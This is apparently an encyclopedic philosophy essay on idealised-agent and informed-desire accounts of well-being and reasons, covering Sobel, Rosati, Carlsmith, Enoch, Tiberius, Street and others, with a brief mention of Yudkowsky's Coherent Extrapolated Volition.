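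The cafeteria case is harder for Beck than the sugar binge. Joe prefers cake to fruit one day and fruit to cake the next, but he may never hold both preferences at once, and each may fit everything else he thinks that day. Beck notes that the requirements philosophers have worked out mostly concern attitudes held at a single time, and that purification will also need requirements that apply over time. Until someone supplies these, there may be no incoherence in Joe's preferences for purification to remove.

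### Valuing opportunity instead

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes ranking the sets of options people choose from instead of what they choose. As Fumagalli explains in *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022), Sugden thinks it is in people's interest to be able to satisfy any preferences they might come to have. One set gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set and something else the person might conceivably want. Adding yoghurt to the cafeteria's cake and fruit would be an improvement, even if Joe's choice among the three changed every day.

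Sugden argues that citizens can agree to have more options without first making their preferences consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at 70 you will want to take a cruise or leave your money to a home for stray dogs. He addresses his advice to citizens who are deciding which rules to accept, rather than to a planner who wants to improve their lives.

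Fumagalli objects that this view can't compare two sets of options unless one contains the other, so it can't rank cake and fruit against cake and yoghurt. It also can't help the cafeteria manager choose between displays, because both offer Joe the same desserts. Nor can it judge the effect of opening a border to trade when some prices rise and a person loses some options while gaining others. Sugden has sketched an extension that measures opportunity by what groups of people could achieve by trading among themselves. By this measure, opening the border increases opportunity even if some individuals have fewer options afterwards.

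Some people would prefer fewer options. In *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021), Dold and Rizzo argue that Sugden neglects people's ability to find their way among their options, especially when those options shape their preferences. The residents of a small town may wish that a new hypermarket had never opened, because they know they won't resist it. Sugden replies that people can look after their sense of control through their choices, as they look after their health. But he admits that he said little about people who know they lack self-control, and that he may have been too ready to assume they are rare.

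Thoma's test also leaves many options unranked, but it ranks some. Sugden's criterion gives us no way to judge whether Joe did well to take the cake. That may be acceptable in a theory of how markets should work, but not in a theory of what is good for Joe.

### Taking errors away

The critique is most damaging to accounts that expect to reach the ideal self by removing errors. Harsanyi's theorem needs a complete ranking from each person, and nothing guarantees that correcting false beliefs and bad logic will leave one. If Joe corrects every error and still can't rank cake against fruit, the utilities an economist assigns to the two will partly reflect the economist's own decision. Smith's account is less vulnerable because he expects deliberation to create new desires as well as remove old ones, so he doesn't have to claim that the ideal self was in Joe from the start.

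Like SuperReasoner, Railton's A+ knows everything and makes no mistakes in pursuing its ends. Railton can accept an A+ that has no preference about which dessert Joe should want. It is a bigger problem if A+ favours the cake when thinking about pleasure and the fruit when thinking about health, because Joe already knows what cake is like, so more knowledge won't fix this.

Asking for vivid knowledge may even make things worse. Brandt wanted people to call the facts to mind as vividly as possible, but the cafeteria display works by making some facts more vivid than others. A defender of Brandt could require every relevant fact to be equally vivid. But then the pleasure of one slice of cake would occupy Joe's mind as fully as the risk of heart disease, which might introduce a distortion rather than correct one.

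## Is there one ideal self for each person?

Even if every fact about the cake could be equally vivid to Joe, someone would still have to decide how to present the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can change people's desires in different ways depending on how they are presented. One smoker might learn about lung cancer from a table of figures, and another from visiting a cancer ward. The visit is more vivid, but the table gives a better idea of how many smokers fall ill. Giving one smoker both wouldn't settle how much attention each deserves. In the disease problem, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same result. Someone with full information would know both descriptions, but not which to have in mind when choosing.

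Campbell (2006) quotes a further objection from Velleman in *Phenomenal Well-Being*. No human being can know everything, so an all-knowing version of someone would need a very different mind. Many different changes might produce such a mind, and what the person wanted might depend on which change was made. Asking what a woman would want if she knew everything may then be like asking what colour a white house would be if somebody repainted it. We could specify one change, but we would need a reason for choosing it other than liking the result.

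### Knowing a life from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach to a person's good is unworkable. To say which of two lives would be better for someone, the ideal self must know what each would be like. Sobel thinks that some lives can be known only by living them, and he asks how one person could live them all.

The ideal self could live each possible life in turn and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Campbell gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her only the first time. The same problem affects whole ways of life. Suppose a woman could have been a concert pianist in Vienna or a farmer in a remote village, and that the farmer is content partly because she has never known anything else.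 If the ideal self lives in Vienna first, she will learn what the village is like for a former pianist, not for someone who has known only the village. If she lives in the village first, she will experience Vienna as a former farmer.

Alternatively, she could lose her memory before each life and recover all her memories at the end. Each life would then feel as it should, but she couldn't compare it with the others while living it. She could compare them at the end, but only as someone who remembers every life, unlike the person who lived each one. Remembering the village alongside Vienna may be very different from being happy there.

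Sobel has two further worries about this ideal self, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. Recovering so many lives at once might drive her mad. And after experiencing such perfection, she might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. A defender could stipulate that the ideal self is sane and fair-minded. On madness, Sobel answers that anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her might be unable to stay sane. The argument about memory is harder to avoid by stipulation, because it concerns what it takes to know a life. Even a sane person can't remember Vienna and also see the village as someone who has never left it.

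Don Loeb raised more practical difficulties in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). Learning enough would take many lifetimes, and the person's judgements might keep changing as she learned more. Repeating an experience could also make her bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that wiping her memory would prevent the boredom, since each repetition would feel like the first. Another possible reply is that an ideal self never gets bored, but some people's boredom is part of their taste, and it isn't obvious how to remove the boredom without changing the taste.

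### Comparing flavours and comparing lives

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that no single point of view could hold all this information. As Norlin explains, her argument depends on a contrast between choosing an ice cream and choosing a life. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change anyone's tastes, so the same person can then try peach. But someone who chooses between a life of caring about other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be the right sort of person for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she had no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

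Norlin objects that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficult problems. Campbell describes how the comparison might work. In his account, the ideal self lives each life with her memory wiped, then compares the lives two at a time by how satisfying they felt, reliving them as often as she needs to. A life scores two points for each win and one for each comparison she can't decide. Suppose she can't decide between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but X was clearly more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so she can rank all three.

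Rosati might say that nobody can, at the same moment, fully appreciate both a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. Campbell agrees, but points out that people can compare the tastes of chocolate and strawberry even though they can't taste them separately at the same moment. He also expects different ideal selves to agree, because they relive exactly the same feelings and only have to report which felt better. He suggests that even a laboratory rat might be able to do this by pressing levers.

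Campbell gets this agreement by asking the ideal self an easier question than Railton does. Campbell's ideal self reports how satisfying each life was, whereas Railton's has to say what she would want the actual person to want. Campbell allows that someone's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that her ideal self might not want it for her. To decide what to want, the ideal self has to weigh satisfaction against decency, achievement and other things. People of different characters weigh these differently, and the rat example doesn't help with that. So Campbell may have shown that one mind can compare very different lives, but only by a standard fixed in advance, and a subjectivist can't fix that standard without telling people what to want.

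### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also argues that even if an all-knowing version of each person is possible, the actual person may have no reason to follow its advice. She holds that a person's good must connect with something that person cares about. Imagine a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how this hurts them. Her ideal self would need empathy to understand their discomfort, and so might want her to be kinder. Norlin compares the woman's likely response to that of someone who hates chocolate and sees no need to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

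Railton has an answer to the pie example, because his A+ asks what A should want in A's actual condition, which includes hating chocolate. The friends example is harder, because A+ has acquired a new concern for other people, which may influence the advice. Shemmer (2011) notes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that Rosati also worries full information changes people so much that it could give them traits we would find repugnant.

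Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes would be for the better. He also thinks the theory can count a person's ideals among her present motives. If the tactless woman would like to be a kinder friend, the advice connects with something she cares about. This helps only when people have such ideals. The claim that the changes are beneficial also needs a standard of benefit. If that standard is what the informed self wants, a change that made her ruthless could count as beneficial as easily as one that made her kind.

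Others reject Rosati's starting point. Sarch (2010) argues that none of her five arguments for it succeeds, so something may be good for a person who is incapable of caring about it. Campbell finds it reasonable to say that an addict who has to give up his drug is better off, for the sake of his dignity or autonomy, even if he will never appreciate it. Campbell may be right, but many people are drawn to idealised-agent accounts because they want to keep a person's good close to what moves that person. For them, giving up that connection to keep the ideal self would be a serious loss.

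Shemmer tries to preserve the ideal-self account by limiting what the ideal self can recommend. The ideal self can't reasonably want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person, so there must be some rational way to acquire it. The ideal self can therefore give only advice that it could justify with information it can reliably convey. Shemmer concludes that this account avoids the problems of other versions but conflicts with ordinary ideas of what is good for people. For example, someone might come to love a difficult kind of music only through experiences that no one could put into words. The music still seems good for her, even if nobody could have given her a convincing reason to start wanting it.

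### Knowing enough

These problems come largely from the demand for complete information, so a theory could ask for less. Norlin's suggestion that people need only know what they are capable of knowing avoids the chameleon problem. Rosati might accept it, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Such an ideal self is much closer to the actual person, who therefore has more reason to trust that self.

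Loeb objects that if we count only the science of a person's own time, what is good for people will depend implausibly on what their contemporaries happen to know. A smoker in 1900 could have read everything available on tobacco and still wanted to smoke. It would be odd to say that smoking was good for him and stopped being good for smokers like him when the evidence of harm appeared. Norlin's standard may handle this case better, since the smoker was capable of understanding the later evidence, but then we have to say which discoveries count as within his reach.

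It is also hard to say how much information is enough. We might stop when further facts would no longer change what the person wants, but to know we had reached that point, we would need to know how the remaining facts would affect her, and they may include what it is like to live in Vienna. Requiring only a modest amount of information allows many ideal selves, because two improved versions of one person, like two different people, can be equally well informed after reading different books.

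### When ideal selves disagree

A person's outlook also changes with age. Campbell asks whether we should idealise Susan as she was at 5, as she was at 20, or as she is now, at 50. If people judge best at the end of their lives, we would have to idealise the old woman she will become, but she could become many different old women. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices.

If a person has several possible ideal selves, one solution is to let them vote. Adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, crazy88 and a co-author imagine a parliament of improved versions of one person, who started from different ages and developed along different paths. They vote on what the person should do and can trade votes. No member has to live every possible life, so none has to lose her memory. But this also means that none of them can compare all the lives, and if most possible lives would drive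 the person mad, a randomly selected parliament might consist mostly of mad members. The parliament's inventors offer it as a way to learn what someone values, and concede that it may fail as a definition of what they value.

Voting doesn't help the job-seeker. If the parliament has one member for each way of breaking the circle, their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In a vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Every member is consistent, but the parliament has the same circular preferences the job-seeker started with. Trading votes could break the deadlock if one member cared more than the others, but we would first need a way to compare how much they care.

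Perhaps we should accept the disagreement. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some men are certainly bald. Similarly, one life could count as better than another for someone if all her ideal selves agree that it is, and otherwise the two would go unranked. This is a good reply when the disagreements are marginal. But if her ideal selves disagree about whether to have children, or whether to care about other people at all, the choices on which she most wanted advice go unranked. We would also have to say who counts as an ideal self, since a single brainwashed one would be enough to prevent agreement.

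### Insight or brainwashing?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2021 essay that there may be no neutral way to decide which improvements to a person are the right ones. He assumes that real people are a tangle of beliefs, habits and wants, with no place in the brain where their values are written down. If there were such a place, we could leave it alone while giving people more knowledge and intelligence, but we could also read their values directly and wouldn't need an ideal self. On an idealised-agent account, a person's values are whatever emerges from improving that person, so we can't choose a method of improvement by checking that it preserves their values.

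He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If her ideal self has to know everything, it presumably has to know the novel. We might distrust any influence that could have persuaded her of anything, such as a hypnotist's, but the novel passes this test because it works through what it says. The test also counts against most people's attachment to the town they grew up in, since they would have become attached to a different town just as easily, and few of us think those attachments illegitimate.

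More information would correct the gin drinker's belief about his glass, but it won't settle the matter. Carlsmith points out that if facts don't determine what people should want for its own sake, knowing all the facts won't determine it either. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's general principles and one's judgements about cases until they fit together. But this requires deciding how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Scientists can favour whatever balance tends to give true results, but if the procedure itself makes its result correct, there is no independent truth to test the procedure against.

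The person could choose the procedure for constructing their ideal self. But people may be as undecided about this as about everything else, and Carlsmith suspects that their choice might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. Someone might also choose a procedure that ends all enquiry immediately and protects their present beliefs. Replying that they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed is circular, because it uses their ideal self to decide how to construct their ideal self.

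It is also not enough for the ideal self to approve of the procedure that produced it. If we brainwashed someone into caring only about making paperclips, he would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led him to make paperclips. We could add more checks, for example by having ten copies of the person think for a thousand years while ten others examine every step. But Carlsmith sees no reason to stop at ten copies rather than a hundred, or at a thousand years rather than a billion.

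This would matter much less if most reasonable procedures led to the same values. Carlsmith considers that possible, and thinks there would probably be some agreement even if they didn't. Hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for almost anyone. There is more reason to doubt that they would agree on less bizarre questions. In a brief experiment, the order of the cases influenced even philosophers' moral judgements, although such an experiment can't show where unlimited reflection would lead.

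A well-known proposal in AI research relies on such agreement both within and between people. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would then act on these wishes where they converge and leave options open where they don't. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The proposal can achieve little unless people's wishes converge on a good deal, though it doesn't assume they would converge on everything. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting methods may lead to different results, each best by its own criterion. He wouldn't mind which one we got, as long as it made the world a good place to live. That may be sensible for an engineer,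 but it relies on a standard of a good place to live that doesn't come from any one of the methods.

### Deciding what to become

Carlsmith concludes that people can't discover all their values by asking what an ideal self would want, and have to create some of them by choosing. A friend of his was troubled by the thought that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, even if a procedure he once trusted would produce it. On this view, ideal selves are possible advisers, and each person decides how far to follow them. Carlsmith compares the view to existentialism and admits that he hasn't fully worked it out, including how such a choice can be more than arbitrary.

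One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why the choice of an ideal self shouldn't be arbitrary. The reader argued that some arbitrariness is unavoidable because people begin with instincts and desires they never chose. Carlsmith had described the creative choice as "infallible", which the reader found as odd as calling someone's taste in food infallible. Carlsmith partly agreed, but answered that choosing a career feels different from picking one of two identical bales of hay, and that people do worry about getting choices like a career wrong. That worry is hard to explain if the choice itself creates the standard for getting it right.

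Another reader objected that nobody can choose freely among the possible advisers, because whatever makes a person trust one of them comes from the same nature and history as her other attitudes. Carlsmith had argued that a person's present attitudes are too conflicted and open to error to select a procedure. If her choice of adviser expresses those attitudes, it may be just as unreliable, and if it doesn't, it is unclear in what sense the choice is hers.

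Other readers defended a more practical use for ideal selves. A tired, hurried person can reasonably defer to a version of herself who has slept and has a free afternoon, and that version can decide whom to trust next. Each step is small enough for her to understand. But even small steps can favour one of her conflicting desires over another, and the longer the series, the further the result may be from what she would have agreed to.

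How much a person should defer may also depend on how sure she already is. The same commenter pointed out that someone with firm convictions has something to lose by following a procedure, even if the procedures don't converge, because a long process of reflection might replace her convictions with values she now rejects. He added that the setting could affect the outcome. Many people devote themselves to fighting poverty or disease because others are suffering and time is short. An ideal self who had unlimited leisure while the world was paused would not feel that urgency and might never form the same commitment.

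The lack of a neutral procedure might also reflect our ignorance. A philosopher could define a true mathematical statement as one that an ideal thinker would believe, and this might be the best available account until somebody found a more direct one. A reader suggested that the appeal to ideal selves could be a similar placeholder until we understand what value is. Carlsmith replied that he had once thought of it this way, but that "do whatever your idealisation procedure tells you" is too poorly defined to serve even as a placeholder.

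## Why idealise, and can a theory of value do without it?

If the ideal self is so hard to pin down, subjectivists need a good reason to bring it in. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that they don't have one. In his example, someone who wants to know the time has reason to check their watch's batteries and clean its mechanism, because the watch shows the right time only when it works properly. But if the watch's reading made the time what it is, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and nobody would have a reason to check the batteries.

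Subjectivists seem to think that something like pineapple is good for people because they want it. If so, the want can't be right or wrong, and it is unclear why anyone should correct it. Correcting wants would make sense if some things were good for people whether or not they wanted them, and informed people were better at noticing those things, but subjectivists deny that anything is good in this way. Enoch concludes that subjectivists can either count people's actual wants and accept absurd results, or correct the wants and implicitly rely on values that don't depend on them.

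One reply is that appealing to ideal selves gives the right answers about cases like the glass of petrol. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but many theories could be made to fit the same cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Sobel doubts that philosophers chose ideal selves to get these answers. Someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to pick an all-knowing adviser, since critics often complain that nobody can tell what such an adviser would want. Even if Sobel is right, philosophers still need a reason to idealise.

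Lewis appealed to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our wants more afterwards. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that imagination helps us see a value that is already there.

The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a different argument, about morality. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for the person who disapproves, nobody could be mistaken and reflection would be pointless. The same would be true of value if wanting something were enough to make it good for the person who wants it. The argument is a good reason to reject the simplest form of subjectivism, but Enoch could take it as evidence for values that don't depend on anyone's reactions.

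### Wanting the real thing

Sobel answers that information shows people what it is they want. A woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart imagines a happy marriage, but the one she would actually get is miserable, so in one sense she doesn't want it. Sobel admits it is still natural to say she wants to marry him, but an informed desire would respond to the actual marriage instead of her false picture of it. Subjectivists who think that people benefit from getting what they want therefore have a reason, within their own view, to require that desires be informed.

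He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clear the person's palate between flavours, test them when they were equally hungry, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste didn't always spoil the same flavour. These precautions make sense even if a person's favourite flavour is simply the one they like most. The tester doesn't need to know the answer beforehand and could run the test blind. As with the ordinary watch, there is a fact to get right, in this case what each flavour tastes like.

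Enoch also argues that subjectivists should count actual wants by default. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as they are. This is close to Rosati's doubt about the ideal self's authority. Sobel replies that people don't usually find their better-informed wants alien. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd to avoid asking for fear of acquiring a stranger's desires.

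The ice-cream test works because one scoop hardly changes the person who tastes the next. But living one life changes how a person experiences the next, as Sobel himself argued in 1994. He accepts that an idealisation loses its justification to the extent that it can't give people an accurate forecast. So his answer explains why a subjectivist would want an all-knowing ideal self, but not how one could exist.

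It also justifies only part of the idealisation. Kauppinen points out in *Fittingness and Idealization* that it supports at best one aspect of theories about a person's good. The job-seeker's case shows that it does not justify requiring consistency. They have tried each commute and know what each job pays, so all three preferences concern the real jobs, but the preferences still form a circle. Enoch maintains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that his challenge stands, and he seems to be right about consistency.

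Sobel's answer works better for reflectiveness. Someone who is furious or half asleep may know the facts and still fail to picture them accurately, so calm and attention help in the way a clean palate helps a taster. But Lewis also relies on desires about desires. The smoker may know exactly what a cigarette is like, yet no forecast explains why his wish to be free of the craving should outrank the craving. Smith pressed this point against Humean accounts, which base reasons on desires, arguing that they have no grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger.

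Sobel mentions another possible answer. If the job of reason is to find out what is true, then desires formed with complete and accurate information are as rational as desires can be. Someone who thinks that rationality also requires coherence could extend the answer to cover consistency. Sobel sets this answer aside because Williams and Lewis, for example, never required complete information. Lillehammer had already objected that it relies on a norm of rationality, which subjectivists can't take for granted if they hope to explain such norms in terms of desires.

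### What it takes to value something

Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders of idealising have both overlooked the different roles it can play. One part of a subjectivist theory links a person's good to what that person values, and another part explains what valuing is. In *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism* (2017), he ties a person's good to what the actual person values and puts the idealising into the explanation of valuing. On this account, people value something only if they would favour it after fully considering what it might be like.

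Suppose a girl wants to be a vet but pictures only healthy puppies. On this view, whether she values the career depends on how she would feel about it with the surgery and the grieving owners in mind. Asking her to think about them is meant to find out what she values, not to improve it. This is a neat reply to Enoch, because a passing want can misrepresent what someone values even if nothing is valuable independently of people. A drawback is that if the surgery would put her off, the view implies that she never valued the career, even if she had spent years working towards it.

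Dorsey also asks which attitudes a person would keep if their attitudes were made minimally coherent, because it can be unclear what someone with conflicting attitudes values. It is certainly unclear how the job-seeker ranks the jobs, but the natural conclusion is that they have no definite ranking. It doesn't follow that their real ranking is the one they would have after giving up a preference, especially when giving up any one of the three would make the rest coherent.

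### The analogy with colour

Marko Jurjako, who defends an account on which reasons depend on people's reactions, compares reasons to colours. Suppose being red is just a tendency to look red to people. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, but we still call it white, because we go by how it looks in ordinary daylight. So even if colours depend on our reactions, some reactions can count for more than others.

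This is a good answer to the general claim that correcting a reaction makes sense only if the reaction tracks something independent. But ordinary daylight is an undemanding standard. Nobody thinks the wall's real colour is the one it would appear to have to someone with perfect eyesight who had seen every other wall in the world. Daylight is also useful partly because most people see much the same colours in it. If half of us saw the wall as white at noon and half as green, we would have no agreed colour for it. The analogy therefore supports discounting what people want when drunk or panicking, but gives little support to Railton's A+.

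Jurjako's book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024) also considers changing what we mean by a reason. Enoch had conceded that his objection doesn't defeat proposals of this kind. That is a large concession, since Sobel says that Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton offered their theories in this spirit.

Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, asks why we should revise the concept of moral reasons instead of dropping it. Sun suggests that people have this concept because some things seem to matter whatever anyone wants. If nothing matters in that way, keeping the term for something else may defeat the purpose of having it. This objection has less force against theories of a person's good. Few people think pineapple would be good for someone who was never going to enjoy it, so there is less to revise.

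Jurjako suggests that we may not need to revise anything. In some studies, people say that both sides of a moral disagreement can be right, which sounds as if they already think morality depends on people's minds. Sun replies that they may only mean that the same act can be right in one situation and wrong in another. People are more likely to say that someone must be mistaken when the disagreement is about something terrible, such as selling children. This pattern makes sense if they can't imagine a situation that would excuse the act, but it is hard to see why the seriousness of a wrong should affect their theory of what morality is.

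### Avoiding trouble

Kauppinen offers a justification for idealising that could cover information, reflection and consistency together. He starts from the trouble people get into when they act on every immediate reaction or desire, which may lead to ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, none of which they want. So they learn to gather information, think about what they will want later, and aim for coherence. An ideal point of view, on this account, is the one that most reliably avoids such trouble.

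Kauppinen takes the idea from Hume and Adam Smith and applies it to morality and art as well. In morality the problem is conflict with other people, so the ideal judge is an impartial and sympathetic spectator. In art the problem is boredom, so the ideal judge is an experienced critic free of prejudice.

How much idealising this justifies depends on how much trouble the idealising prevents. Choosing good wallpaper doesn't require having lived as a farmer in a remote village, so a calm, well-informed adviser is usually enough. Whether the adviser must also be coherent depends on whether incoherence causes trouble, and Arkes and colleagues found little evidence that it does. The job-seeker would be in trouble if all three offers arrived at once, because whichever job they chose, they would prefer another. But any of the three corrected rankings would solve this problem, so the need to avoid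 trouble doesn't favour one over the others.

Another difficulty is that Kauppinen describes the trouble, in the case of a person's own interests, as failing to get what one wants for oneself. If so, the ideal point of view is a reliable way to satisfy the wants a person actually has over the course of a life. It is then like the ordinary watch, which is worth repairing because the time doesn't depend on it. A subjectivist could accept this and keep the ideal self as an adviser, but would no longer need it to explain what makes things good for people.

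These answers justify only a modest ideal self, one that knows what the options are like, pays attention, and isn't drunk, exhausted or in a panic. None of the answers shows that this self's preferences must be transitive or satisfy independence, which is awkward for Harsanyi and Smith, whose theories need a coherent self.

### Counting the desires people have

Sugden's opportunity criterion does without an ideal self because it doesn't judge people's choices. A theory of what is good for someone has to judge them, and Chris Heathwood tries to do so using only people's actual desires. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he defends the view that people benefit when they get something they want for its own sake and still want when they get it.

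The first condition deals with the glass of petrol, which the man wants only as a means to a gin and tonic. Donald Hubin treats such cases the same way in his theory of reasons. Since the man is wrong only about the means, we don't have to ask what he would want if he knew everything.

Heathwood calls the second condition concurrence. Someone who wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, when he has stopped caring, gains nothing from it. The woman who marries her sweetheart will presumably stop wanting the marriage once she discovers what it is like, and from then on it does her no good. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, still wants the milk while he is drinking it, so it benefits him a little. But the milk also makes him feel worse, which frustrates other desires, so he is worse off overall. A drawback of concurrence is that a mother who wants her children to thrive after her death gains nothing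 if they do.

Enoch thinks that theories like Hubin's face the same challenge as idealising ones, because they also have to explain why some desires count and others don't. Hubin seems to have a good answer, since satisfying a desire that rests on a mistake about means gives people nothing they care about. Sobel adds that counting every desire, as Enoch's default requires, would include desires that people disown. Including those desires fits poorly with the aim of keeping people's good from being alien to them.

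Heathwood can account for Joe's changing attitude to cake by adding up his satisfied and frustrated desires, without deciding which attitude reflects the real Joe. Suppose cake would satisfy a desire of strength 5 at lunch, and fruit a desire of strength 2, but after eating cake Joe has a frustrated desire of strength 1 each time he looks in the mirror. If he looks twice, the cake is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so it is better for him than the fruit. If he looks four times, it is worth only 1, so the fruit is better. If frustrated desires count only while Joe has them, then which food is better for him depends on how often he looks in the mirror, which may seem odd.

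The job-seeker is a harder case. A theory that gives each job a total can't rank the jobs in a circle, because totals are numbers. But to work out the totals, we need to know how strongly the job-seeker wants money and free time, and their choices are conflicting evidence of this. Perhaps the strength of their desire for money is fixed, and at least one of the choices doesn't reflect it. If so, we need a way to find out which. If the strength of the desire really changes with the comparison, there is no single total for each job. Concurrence doesn't help, since whichever job they had, they would rather have another.

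### Looking at the right situation

Eden Lin argues in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) that subjectivists can handle the standard cases without idealising. To find out whether something would be good for a person, we should look at the attitudes they would have if they had it. The person who has never tasted pineapple would like it if they ate some, so it would be good for them. They don't have to be all-knowing or unusually rational to like it. In the sweetheart case, the woman would dislike the marriage if she were in it, so it would not be good for her. Lin rejects subjectivism for other reasons, so this is not a defence of Lin's own theory of welfare.

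This approach avoids the problem of the watch because it only makes sure that we consult people's attitudes at the right time, and doesn't correct those attitudes.

For the job-seeker, the question becomes how much they would like each job while doing it. If they would be cheerful in A, irritable in B and worn out in C, A would be best for them, whatever they preferred beforehand. But if they would resent each job because they preferred another, the circle would return. Comparing how much they would like three jobs in three different situations also requires a common scale, which their choices among the jobs don't provide.

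A choice can also change people so that they like its results. If Carlsmith's altruist reads the novel that makes her an egoist, she will be pleased with her selfish new life, and on this approach her pleasure counts in its favour. A similar problem arises for someone who has grown used to oppression. An idealiser can say that a woman brought up to expect little would want more if she knew what else was possible. If only her attitudes within each life matter, a freer life is better for her if she would like it more, but the two lives are equally good for her if she would be equally content in both.

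### Fit among values

Valerie Tiberius keeps a much more modest form of idealising. In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), she argues that people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfil, over time, values that suit them. To value something, in her sense, is to have a fairly stable pattern of wanting it, having feelings about it and judging that it matters. If a woman believes she should be a lawyer like her mother but dreads every day in court, her judgement and feelings conflict. She could leave the law, move to a kind of legal work she enjoys, or change her idea of what success as a lawyer involves.

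This gives consistency a justification that doesn't depend on values existing independently of people. If someone's good consists in fulfilling their values, then values that interfere with each other are a problem, because the person can't fulfil them all. But this argument justifies consistency only between aims that compete for the same time, money or effort. Someone who makes both Allais choices violates the independence axiom without necessarily frustrating any of their values, particularly if security is one of them.

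For the three jobs, Tiberius's approach suggests asking what the money and the time are for. The imaginary job-seeker cares only about pay and travel, but a real one might want the money for a house and the time for their children. Suppose they work 230 days a year. Moving from A to B, or from B to C, adds 30 minutes of travel a day, or 115 hours a year, and pays 2,000 more, which is about 17 for each hour lost. If an hour with the children is always worth more than that to them, they should rank the jobs A, B, C. If it is always worth less, they should rank them C, B, A. Job B could come first only if some hours were worth more than others, for example because the first extra half-hour would replace television and the second would replace bedtime stories.

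A person who thought this through might break the circle without consulting an all-knowing self. But they might find that they have no idea what an hour with their children is worth in money, and Tiberius's theory doesn't guarantee an answer. There can also be several good ways to make someone's values fit together. The lawyer might be equally fulfilled by leaving the law to paint or by staying and giving up painting. She could also make her values fit together more easily by caring about fewer things. To explain why that would usually be a loss, Tiberius has to count how much a person fulfils as well as how well their values fit together, which means judging how important each value is to them.

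Joe may be better off with this theory than with any meant to determine which dessert he really prefers. He values both resolution and spontaneity, and they conflict only if he has to choose between them once and for all. Over a year of lunches he can have fruit on most days and cake on some, although his values may not determine how often he should have each.

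## Is it defensible to judge a person's mistakes by that person's own standards?

On the own-standards view, something is a person's mistake only if it fails standards that the person accepts or would accept. If Joe's values don't determine how often he should have cake, a critic who says he has it too often must be relying on someone else's standard. On this view, the critic may be right that Joe's diet is unhealthy but wrong to call it his mistake. Philosophers and economists have reached the own-standards view in different ways, and they disagree about what a person's standards are.

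### Four versions of the view

In Bernard Williams's account, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead the person to that decision from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires. In *Internal and external reasons*, deliberation includes fitting two aims into one day, deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, and imagining an outcome clearly enough to stop wanting it, as well as finding means to ends.

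Williams takes his main example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks Owen has no reason to enlist, whatever his family says, if sound deliberation from what he cares about would not lead him to enlist.

Sharon Street has developed a similar idea into a general theory of reasons called constructivism. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that, on this theory, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. She can be wrong about her reasons, but Street writes that "any mistakes she makes will, in the end, be on her own terms".

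Street imagines two simple creatures. One values only its own survival, and the other values only its own death. Both find a plant that they don't know is poisonous. The first creature has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither is wrong to value what it does, because it has no other values to test that one against. A creature with several values can also go wrong by holding a value that conflicts with the rest.

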